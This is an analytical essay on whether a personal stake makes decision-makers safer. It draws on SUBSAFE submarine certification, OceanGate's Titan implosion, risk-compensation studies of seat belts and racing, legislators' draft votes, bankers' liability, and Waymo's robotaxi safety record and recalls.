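Some audits check whether a shipyard or supplier follows the rules in general, while others examine a particular submarine and its records before it goes on trials.

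Three separate authorities, none of whom has to go on the dive, must then agree that the submarine is fit to dive to its full depth. They are the programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, the engineers who set the technical requirements, and the office responsible for safety and quality. A manager who is running late can choose among the options the engineers accept but cannot overrule them.

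### Submarine losses before and after SUBSAFE

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by now. It has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Crews shared their submarine's fate both before and after 1963, so shared fate cannot explain the improvement.

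It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to SUBSAFE. Many of the 16 were small, primitive boats from the first decades of submarines. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963 the Navy lost only three: Cochino after a battery fire, Stickleback in a collision, and Thresher. SUBSAFE is not designed to prevent battery fires or collisions. For the kind of accident it addresses, the fair comparison is one loss in about 18 years before the programme and none in the 63 years since.

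That difference could easily be luck. If a single loss was equally likely at any time in those 81 years, it had a 22 per cent chance of falling in the first 18. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a real difference, because the Navy created SUBSAFE in response to the loss of Thresher, so the period before the programme was bound to end with a disaster.

The Navy also fitted its submarines with stronger systems for blowing the ballast tanks, replaced many brazed joints with welded ones, and found ways to restore propulsion sooner after a reactor shutdown. A better air system could save a flooding submarine even if its records were poor. But SUBSAFE is part of the reason shipyards install and maintain such systems properly, so it is hard to separate the effects of procedure from those of equipment.

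The joints on Thresher are better evidence for the procedure than the count of losses. The submarine sailed with most of them untested, even though the yard had found so many bad ones in its own sample. A rule requiring evidence for every joint would have made the yard find the rest, however anxious or confident the people aboard were. The hull and emergency systems worked in a later accident, when USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005. The collision killed one sailor and tore open the forward ballast tanks, but the pressure hull held and the crew got the submarine to the surface.

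### Titan's hull

Titan belonged to OceanGate, a company in Washington state. Stockton Rush, its co-founder and chief executive, wanted to take paying passengers to the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. The other submersibles that can dive that deep carry two or three people, usually inside a metal sphere, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Rush chose a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes at the ends. It had room for five and was light enough to launch without a purpose-built ship.

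The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the hull in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). The wall of its carbon-fibre cylinder had five layers, each about an inch thick and made from 133 thin sheets. A contractor baked each layer hard before the next one went on top, with glue in between. The fibres wrinkled during this process, and workers ground the ridges flat, which cut through some of the fibres. After the accident, NTSB investigators examined pieces trimmed from the ends of the cylinder and found wrinkles, pores and gaps in the glue.

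This was Titan's second hull. OceanGate had scrapped the first after an employee noticed a crack in 2019. In 2020 it tested two one-third-scale models of the new design, and both failed well short of the Titanic's depth. The company then switched to baking the layers one at a time, which it hoped would reduce the wrinkles, but never tested a model built this way. It skipped that test to save money, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026.

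The full-size hull survived four pressure-tank tests at simulated depths equal to or greater than the Titanic's. Canadian investigators say normal practice would have been to put full-scale models through hundreds or possibly thousands of such cycles. They also tested samples from one of the hull's trimmed ends and found that, around the circumference, the material was only 1.11 times as strong as needed to withstand the pressure. OceanGate's own standard was 1.25.

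Titan went on to reach the Titanic 13 times in 2021 and 2022. Counting the tank tests, the hull had by then survived 17 exposures to that pressure. This was weak evidence of safety, because a hull with a one-in-twenty chance of imploding each time would survive 17 in a row about 42 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the hull was as strong on the last dive as on the first, and it probably wasn't.

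### The bang on dive 80

On 15 July 2022, as Titan was coming up from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a small boat on the surface heard a loud bang. OceanGate told staff and passengers that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. After looking at the data from the hull's sensors, Rush told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the Titanic.

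The sensors had recorded a change. Strain gauges measure how much a material deforms under load, and in an undamaged hull the strain should rise steadily with depth. OceanGate plotted the strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. When the NTSB plotted it against depth, the readings near the surface no longer followed a straight line after dive 80. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated, and that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately.

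OceanGate instead left it outdoors in a Newfoundland car park for part of the winter, where any water in the hull could have frozen and widened the cracks. The following season a ship towed it about 2,900 miles across open sea. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded at about 3,350 metres, on its first deep dive since the previous July.

The investigators disagree about some details. The NTSB thinks the hull suffered further damage of unknown origin after dive 82. The Canadian board thinks damage probably built up with every dive, and could not determine whether the bang caused the change in the readings. According to gCaptain, the US Coast Guard suspects either the forward glued joint or the carbon fibre near it. All three blame the hull's structure, and none of their explanations involves a piloting mistake by Rush that day.

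### Certification and the staff who objected

OceanGate planned to have Titan certified by a classification society, a private body that sets standards for ships, reviews their designs and witnesses tests. It dropped the plan in 2018. Rush told one critic that certification was "too expensive", and he also thought it would take too long. The company began calling Titan "experimental", although the Coast Guard has no such category for vessels that carry passengers. It called the paying passengers "mission specialists" and did not register Titan in any country. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate had deliberately exploited gaps in the rules.

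OceanGate defended its decision not to have Titan certified in a 2019 blog post, arguing that certification does not ensure that operators follow safe procedures. That is true, but it is a reason to check the operators as well. Titan's hull failed because nobody had established how strong it was. A better objection to certification is that official standards can be inadequate. The Navy built Thresher to its own standards, which were not strict enough for a submarine that dived so deep.

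In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations inspected the first hull and wrote a report on its defects. He had seen gaps in pieces cut from the ends of the cylinder, and later compared the pieces to Swiss cheese. He asked for a full inspection and for the window's test results before anyone dived, which is the kind of evidence SUBSAFE requires. Rush dismissed him within days. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint.

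The first director of engineering had lost his job by the end of the following year, shortly after he told Rush that the cracked first hull was finished and refused to approve the planned expedition to the Titanic. He told investigators that he would not have dived in the submersible he had designed, because he didn't trust the people who operated it.

Rush heard similar warnings from outside the company. In 2018 dozens of people in the submersible industry signed a letter saying that OceanGate's approach could end in catastrophe. They never formally sent it, but the chair of the committee that drafted it told Rush what was in it. The Canadian investigators report that experts who raised concerns within the company met resistance, and some left. By 2023 OceanGate had too few people with engineering or marine expertise to recognise what it was missing.

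### What Rush's presence could do

Rush's own life depended on the hull, and he had the power to ground Titan. If he valued the lives of the four people with him on the last dive as much as his own, going aboard increased the loss he had to consider by only a quarter, from four lives to five.

Rush's estimate of the danger mattered far more, as it did for the earlier pilot who misjudged the odds. If the true chance of an implosion was one in 20 and Rush thought it was one in 100,000, he underestimated the danger by a factor of 5,000, and going aboard could not make up for an error of that size. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows what Rush believed or what the true risk was on a given dive.

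There is good evidence that Rush was sincere. In December 2018 he took the first hull to 3,939 metres alone, and he kept diving in the second. But his remark "Let's dive again and see what happens" suggests he was not certain. He was also short of money, according to the first director of engineering, and may have knowingly accepted some danger to keep the company going. Canadian investigators emphasise confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits existing beliefs and explain away the rest.

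Rush also relied on an alarm. Microphones on the hull listened for breaking fibres, and the pilot was to abandon the dive if they detected 50 such events. When a contractor asked how OceanGate had modelled the hull's fatigue, the company answered that the alarm would detect damage in real time. But surfacing from the Titanic's depth and getting everyone out could take more than three and a half hours, and nobody had shown that the alarm would give that much warning. It did not go off after the bang on dive 80. Rush's personal stake may well have encouraged him to take this precaution, but the precaution did almost nothing to reduce the risk.

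Being aboard gave Stockton Rush information about Titan's condition. People inside the first hull heard cracking sounds in 2019, and OceanGate eventually scrapped that hull after finding a visible crack and testing it further. In 2022 the warning was a single bang, and nobody could see the damage without taking Titan apart, which would have required time and money. Bodily cues can draw attention to a danger, but someone still has to interpret them. The crew had hardly any time to do so on the final dive. A message that they had dropped two weights reached the surface about five seconds before the hull failed. The Canadian board thinks they were trying to slow the descent earlier than usual, for unknown reasons, whereas the NTSB describes dropping weights at that depth as standard procedure.

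### A sincere but false signal

A passenger who saw Rush climb into Titan could reasonably have taken it as a sign that the vessel was safe. The copilot was an experienced Titanic explorer, which may have reassured passengers further. Both men were risking their lives, which is far more than anyone risks by making a claim in a brochure.

Unlike Leland and Pyle's entrepreneur, Rush had no inside knowledge to convey by diving, because OceanGate had never measured how many dives the hull could survive. He had also dismissed two of the people best placed to correct him. Passengers would have learned more from the engineering director's refusal to approve the first hull than from Rush's willingness to dive, but that refusal happened inside the company. They could have learned something useful by asking whether anyone independent had approved the hull, since no one had.

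Sharing the passengers' fate also weakened the threat of prosecution as a deterrent. The Coast Guard's report held Rush responsible for the disaster and found that he might have faced criminal charges had he survived, according to the Associated Press' *Titan sub disaster was caused by weak safety and oversight* (2025). A pilot who expects to die in any serious accident has little reason to fear being prosecuted for it. Only a penalty for diving without certification, imposed before any accident, could have added much to the deterrent of risking his own life.

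### Did the filter work?

Rush's death prevented him from building another dangerous submersible, but it came only after he had repeatedly taken passengers to the Titanic, and four other people died with him. A defender of skin in the game could still reply that the system worked in the end, because it removed an overconfident builder. Taleb would say that this selection mechanism matters more than deterrence.

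It also had very few operators to work on. The NTSB lists only nine other crewed submersibles that could dive to 4,000 metres in 2023. All nine operated under a classification society or a military standard, and Canadian investigators found no other crewed deep-diving submersible with carbon fibre in its hull. Rush's death therefore did not leave a safer group of similar operators. The accident may still make others safer because investigators worked out why the hull failed, but they could have learned much of that by testing an empty hull until it broke.

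## Drivers, legislators and bankers whose own stake changed

Nobody knows how Stockton Rush would have run OceanGate if he had never planned to dive in Titan. To learn how a personal stake affects decisions, researchers need people whose stake changed while their job stayed the same. Car safety equipment, the age limits of the American military draft and nineteenth-century marriage laws all produced such changes.

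### Safer cars and riskier driving

A seat belt protects a driver in a crash but does not protect pedestrians. If fear of injury keeps drivers careful, wearing a belt should make them drive more dangerously and kill more pedestrians. Economists use the term "risk compensation" for behaving less carefully after becoming better protected.

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in cars, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. In *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that these studies ignored the safety that buyers would have wanted anyway and how drivers responded to the devices. He concluded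 that the two together had cancelled virtually the whole reduction in deaths. The data suggested that some vehicle occupants had survived at the expense of more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

The earlier accident model predicts complete cancellation for a selfish driver, who accepts a crash probability of c/(kS). If a belt halves S, the harm the driver would suffer in a crash, the driver lets the crash probability double and faces the same expected harm as before. The driver uses the whole benefit of the belt to drive faster or less attentively, which doubles the danger to pedestrians. Drivers who also care about pedestrians, or who worry about a wrecked car or a lost licence, would compensate less because a belt doesn't reduce those losses.

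Gordon Tullock, another economist, applied the same argument in reverse. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* describes him interrupting colleagues who were discussing mandatory safety features. He said the government should instead fit a dagger to the centre of every steering wheel, with its tip an inch from the driver's chest, and asked, "Who would take driving risks then?" According to Reason, Tullock had been making versions of Peltzman's argument for decades.

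Most people would probably drive more slowly behind such a wheel. But the dagger could also set the driver's interests against other people's. Braking hard for a child in the road would throw the driver onto the point, so the driver might be safer not braking.

Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's statistics. *Critical Analysis of Peltzman's Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* objects to his choice of death rates and indirect measures. With these corrected, regulation appeared to have saved lives and left pedestrian deaths unchanged. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation by drivers, but the engineering benefits seemed to "swamp" it. Like Peltzman, they relied on trends over time, which also reflect whatever else was changing on the roads.

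### Taxis and racing cars

*Improved Safety Through Improved Technical Measures* describes an experiment in Munich in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer during an emergency stop. The two groups had about the same number of crashes, but the kinds of crashes differed. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

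The Munich experiment does not isolate the effect of a smaller stake, because better brakes also make a crash easier to avoid, whereas a seat belt matters only once a crash happens. A driver who can stop more reliably might reasonably brake later, even with as much to lose. This idea is older than Peltzman's study. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an argument from the late 1930s that drivers soon learn their new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin.

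A study by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, did not find the same behaviour. Drivers used instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. The brakes made no significant difference to the drivers' speed, following distance or lane changes. The recording equipment may have made them more careful than usual, and a month may be too short to learn what the brakes can do.

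Racing drivers have more reason to take extra risks when their cars become safer, because a small gain in speed can win a race. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit compared 21 years of accident reports from NASCAR, the American stock-car series, with the introduction of new safety rules. They concluded that the rules led to more accidents, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). But Sobel also found fewer deaths overall (Econlib, 2006), so the drivers' extra risk-taking offset only part of the added protection.

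In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR races from a period that, according to the blog post *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), included the introduction of the HANS device. The device restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash but does nothing to prevent one, so it comes much closer than anti-lock brakes to changing only the driver's stake. Pope and Tollison found that the safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Like Peltzman's pedestrians, these bystanders got no protection from the new equipment.

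Formula One drivers may have fully offset safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded most to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them, as the incentive mechanism predicts. But commuters gain only a few minutes by speeding, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary roads.

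### Seat-belt laws

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, explain why risk compensation among ordinary drivers is hard to measure. People in simulators and other controlled tests have no injury or financial loss to fear, so they don't face the trade-off that researchers want to study. Police reports cover only journeys that ended in a crash. Maheshri and Winston think statewide totals can give credible answers, but only to the few questions for which a policy change provides a good comparison.

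Seat-belt laws are one example of a change in drivers' own stake. American states adopted them at different times from December 1984 onwards. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data on belt use and deaths from 1983 to 1997. It separates deaths among vehicle occupants from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a belt can affect only by changing how other people drive.

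The table gives their estimates of the change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1 per cent.

| Method | Vehicle occupants | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing different states | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Comparing each state with itself over time | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| The same, using only changes in belt use that the laws explain | −0.13% | −0.04% |

The first row is more likely to mean that people buckle up more where driving is dangerous than that seat belts kill the people who wear them. Cohen and Einav think this tendency is probably why some earlier studies found risk compensation. The third row largely avoids the problem, because a new law makes people wear belts whether or not their own journey has become more dangerous.

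The final figure, for other road users, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 per cent fewer deaths to 0.20 per cent more. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other road users died each year, so a 1 per cent rise in belt use would have saved about 47 occupants, while any resulting careless driving would have killed at most about 10 other people, or roughly one for every five occupants saved. A second version of Cohen and Einav's calculation implies that additional deaths outside the car cancelled about 13 per cent of the gain, but it is compatible with anything from zero to roughly 40 per cent.

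These percentages leave out any harm that careless drivers did to themselves and their passengers. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. Faster driving by people wearing belts might explain part of the gap, though there is no clear sign of the extra pedestrian deaths it should also have caused. The most reckless drivers may also be the last to wear belts, in which case a law would save fewer lives than crash tests suggest.

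Later data support the main result. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer occupant deaths, and the main estimates showed no effect on other road users. A few alternative estimates showed more deaths outside the car, mostly when they gave populous states more weight. Risk compensation on ordinary roads therefore looks small, though it is probably possible to detect, and there is no good evidence that it cancels most of the benefit of belts.

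### Legislators with sons of draft age

*No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares how two groups in the US Congress voted on the draft between 1917 and 1974, a period that included both World Wars, Korea and Vietnam. Members of one group had sons of draft age, and members of the other had daughters of the same age, who could not be drafted. Because a child's sex is a matter of chance, the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. The main comparison covers 103 votes and 1,427 members with at least one child of draft age.

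On average, these members supported conscription 58 per cent of the time. Having a draft-age son instead of a draft-age daughter reduced support by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the calculation. Belonging to the president's party raised support by a similar amount, 11 points. Sons made no difference on votes unrelated to the draft.

The comparison may understate the effect because members with daughters also faced some risk that the army would draft a son-in-law. Members who had daughters but no sons supported conscription in 61 per cent of votes when a daughter was of draft age and in 67 per cent otherwise.

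Among members with only one son, support for conscription jumped by 18.8 points once the son was over the upper age limit, which averaged about 30. There was no such jump when an only daughter passed the same age.

McGuirk and colleagues also followed individual members over time. A year after a member's youngest son passed the age limit, the member was about 12.5 percentage points more likely to support conscription than in the last year before it, after allowing for the corresponding change among members with daughters. This estimate is less certain than the others, but the rapid change suggests that members were acting out of self-interest. If they had opposed the draft because having a son at risk taught them more about what war does to soldiers and their families, they should have gone on opposing it after the son was safe, since other people's sons were still in danger.

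The effect is also hard to attribute to selection or sensation, because the same person was voting in the same chamber before and after the son's birthday. The son would fight and the member would not, so this was not strictly shared fate. It resembles the clause in Hammurabi's code under which the builder's son was put to death, though here the threat came from the member's own decision.

McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in battle, about 17 times an American's risk of dying in traffic in 2019. A legislator's son might also come home injured, and the legislator might have to use up political favours to keep him out of the war.

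Even so, a single vote seldom decided whether the son would go. He was also one of many men at risk. The House's version of a 1940 plan to raise 800,000 men in a year would have taken about one registrant in 23, which implies about 18 million registrants. A member who cared equally about all of them would have had little reason to change their vote because one was their son. Either members cared very little about strangers' sons, or people don't add up lives in this way. It is much easier to imagine one's own son at war than 18 million strangers.

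Voting against conscription is not always the more careful choice. If a country needs an army to defend itself, a member whose son is at risk may be too reluctant to raise one. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, members with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election, perhaps because voters thought these members were putting their families first. By Vietnam the draft was much less popular. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every member had been exposed, Congress would have reversed 30 of the 88 votes in which a majority favoured conscription, including the Senate's rejection of attempts to end the draft in 1970 and to leave southeast Asia in 1971. A personal stake changed how members voted, but whether it improved their decisions depends on the war.

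### Bankers who married before or after a law

In nineteenth-century New England, a banker's personal liability could depend on his wedding date. Creditors could traditionally claim property that a wife brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property from her husband's debts, but a banker got this protection only if he married after the law took effect. Two men running similar banks in the same region could therefore have different amounts to lose.

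Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied the banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law passed borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Bankers who married after a law passed were probably younger on average, and younger men may be bolder. But age alone does not easily explain why the differences were greatest among bankers whose liability had fallen the most. The fraudulent loans and hidden losses make this case easier to judge than the votes on conscription, because depositors gain nothing from fraud, whereas a bank that takes more risk may simply be serving riskier borrowers. Waikar (2018), writing for Stanford's business school, concludes that banks are better off when their managers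 are liable for bad investments.

### Bank chiefs who owned shares in 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the heads of American banks also had a great deal to lose. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined 95 banks and found that the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million at the end of 2006, about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held just over $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers more than $900 million.

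Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did no better in the financial crisis, and by some measures did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake by how many dollars a chief executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no significant effect. Large cash bonuses didn't explain the losses once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for other differences between the banks.

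The bank chiefs did not sell their shares before the crash, so they suffered enormous losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the chiefs had not foreseen it and had taken risks they thought would benefit shareholders. Like Rush, the chiefs seem to have badly underestimated a danger to themselves.

Some economists still blame the way banks paid their executives. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe a "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis" that pay encouraged executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. Executives had already received large sums from cash bonuses and share sales in earlier years. A chief executive who lost a fortune in 2008 could therefore still have kept a fortune from those years, which figures for share ownership in 2006 would not include.

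### Why liability and shares had different effects

In the New England study, a law determined the bankers' liability, but the bank chiefs Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied had partly chosen how many shares to keep. The overconfidence that Taleb and Sandis describe could therefore explain both the large holdings and the large losses. Risky lending could also have raised the share price for years before the crisis, making the chiefs' shares more valuable. For both reasons, Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results don't show that giving a particular chief more shares would have made the bank more reckless.

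The stakes also differed in kind, because liability only threatens a banker with a loss, whereas shares also reward successful gambles. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, with $90 million funded by depositors and $10 million by shareholders. It considers a gamble with equal chances of gaining $15 million or losing $20 million.

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$15 million | −$10 million | +$2.5 million |
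| Depositors or their insurer | 0 | −$10 million | −$5 million |
| Everybody together | +$15 million | −$20 million | −$2.5 million |

A bank chief executive who owns 1 per cent of the shares can expect to gain $25,000 from a gamble that is expected to lose money overall. Owning 10 per cent raises the expected gain to $250,000, so a larger holding makes the gamble more tempting. If the chief executive were also personally liable for depositors' losses, the gamble would no longer be profitable for them. Even without that liability, a chief executive with their whole fortune in the bank might refuse the gamble for fear of losing everything, which is why Fahlenbrach and Stulz say that large holdings could also encourage caution.

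Some of the New England bankers must also have known the danger. A manager who makes a fraudulent loan or hides a loss knows it is risky, and more liability gives him a reason to stop. But if the bank chiefs in 2006 believed their mortgage investments were sound, neither shares nor personal liability would have made them much more careful.

### When a personal stake changes behaviour

How strongly people responded often had little to do with how much they had at stake. Front-seat belts can prevent 40 to 50 per cent of deaths in crashes, yet drivers hardly reacted to being safer. When a parent had a draft-age son, who faced a 1-in-500 chance of dying in battle, the parent's support for conscription fell by 12 to 19 per cent of its usual level. The possibility of a lawsuit, which threatened doctors with no physical harm, raised spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent. Fuld's bank failed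 even though he had more than $900 million at stake.

A stake seems to influence people when it is large enough to matter and they notice that a particular decision puts it at risk. On an ordinary journey, the chance of a fatal crash is so small that a driver may not feel any safer with a belt on. Racing drivers see serious crashes regularly and can feel how close they are to the limit, so they have more reason to take extra risks when they are better protected. A member of Congress with a 25-year-old son could hardly vote on drafting men of that age without thinking of him. The bank chiefs knew how much their shares were worth, but apparently didn't see that the mortgages they were buying put those shares at risk.

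For a stake to make people more careful, they also need to control the choice that puts it at risk. Drivers choose their speed and bankers choose their loans, but one engineer among thousands can do little about most of the dangers in an airliner. The votes on conscription suggest that control over the outcome isn't always necessary, since legislators could rarely save their sons with a single vote but still chose how to cast it.

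Whether this caution protects other people depends on whose losses the decision-maker shares. Personal liability made a New England banker share losses that would otherwise have fallen on depositors. In 2008, a bank chief's shares lost value along with those of other shareholders, but once the shares were worthless, any further losses fell on other people.

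## Self-driving cars and AI fighter pilots

The software that drives a robotaxi or flies a fighter jet can't be injured in a crash. Waymo's robotaxis still crash much less often than human drivers do, which suggests that caution doesn't depend on having a body to lose. The best-known AI fighter pilot was less cautious. It won its fights by flying straight at its opponent, which training rules forbid human pilots to do.

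### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
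| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With slightly worse luck, Waymo's cars might have had eight or nine, which would still be about 85 per cent below the human figure. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, so its total could rise as more reports arrive.

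The figures include every such crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a Waymo that wasn't parked, whoever was to blame. If another driver runs into the back of a Waymo at a red light and someone is hurt, the crash counts against Waymo.

Human drivers are most at risk themselves in crashes that involve only their own car, such as running into a tree. Over the distance Waymo's cars drove, human drivers would have had about 54 such crashes serious enough to set off an airbag, while Waymo's cars had none. A driver who hits a pedestrian is much less likely to be hurt. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. They therefore did better than people both where drivers' own lives are at risk and where they mostly aren't.

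Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

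### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but human drivers don't report many of theirs to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

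The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. It also adjusts for some parts of a city being more dangerous than others. Suppose that human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their average is 1.6. If a robotaxi drives three fifths of its miles downtown, it should be compared with human drivers who do the same, whose average would be 2.8.

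The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was slightly higher.

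Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but the size of the difference is uncertain because estimates of the human rate vary widely. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They used the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the streets where robotaxis drive most, and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, a tenth of the higher estimate and about half of the lower one.

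Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole difference, since Waymo also had far fewer crashes in which airbags went off, and airbags go off in empty cars too.

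Both benchmarks include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive person would come closer to Waymo's record. But the drunk and distracted drivers drove that way even though they were also risking their own lives.

Self-driving software can also be far more dangerous than a human driver. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Neither Autoware nor Waymo's software has a body to lose, so the difference in their safety must come from how people built and tested them.

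### Closed lanes, floods and school buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that happens not to end in a crash, and Waymo's cars have done a good deal of it. In April 2026, a Waymo safety committee began reviewing six incidents from that month. The company later recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive at highway speed into lanes closed for construction, InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

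The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Another Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

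Later that month Waymo announced two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerned the closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

After stopping for a school bus, Waymo's cars sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo changed the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the change had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after Waymo finished installing the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On faster roads, the cars could also slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The NTSB is investigating a crash in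 which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

The flood recall is the closest thing here to a failure that fear might have prevented, because a person who sees deep water ahead has an obvious reason to stop. But fear for their own safety would not make a human driver stop for a school bus, since passing it endangers the children and not the driver.

### Where a robotaxi's caution comes from

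A self-driving system predicts what the people and vehicles around it will do, compares possible paths and chooses one with a low cost. A very simple version of the cost is

delay + W × probability of a collision,

where W is the number of seconds of delay that the designers treat as being as bad as a collision. Suppose that overtaking a cyclist now would save 10 seconds, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting them. The car waits if W is more than a million seconds, or about 12 days. W has the same function as λ, the weight that a person gives to harm to others, except that engineers choose it.

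A high W is useless if the car badly underestimates the danger. If the software puts the chance of hitting the cyclist at 1 in 100 million, the car overtakes unless W is more than a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Stockton Rush made this kind of mistake about Titan's hull.

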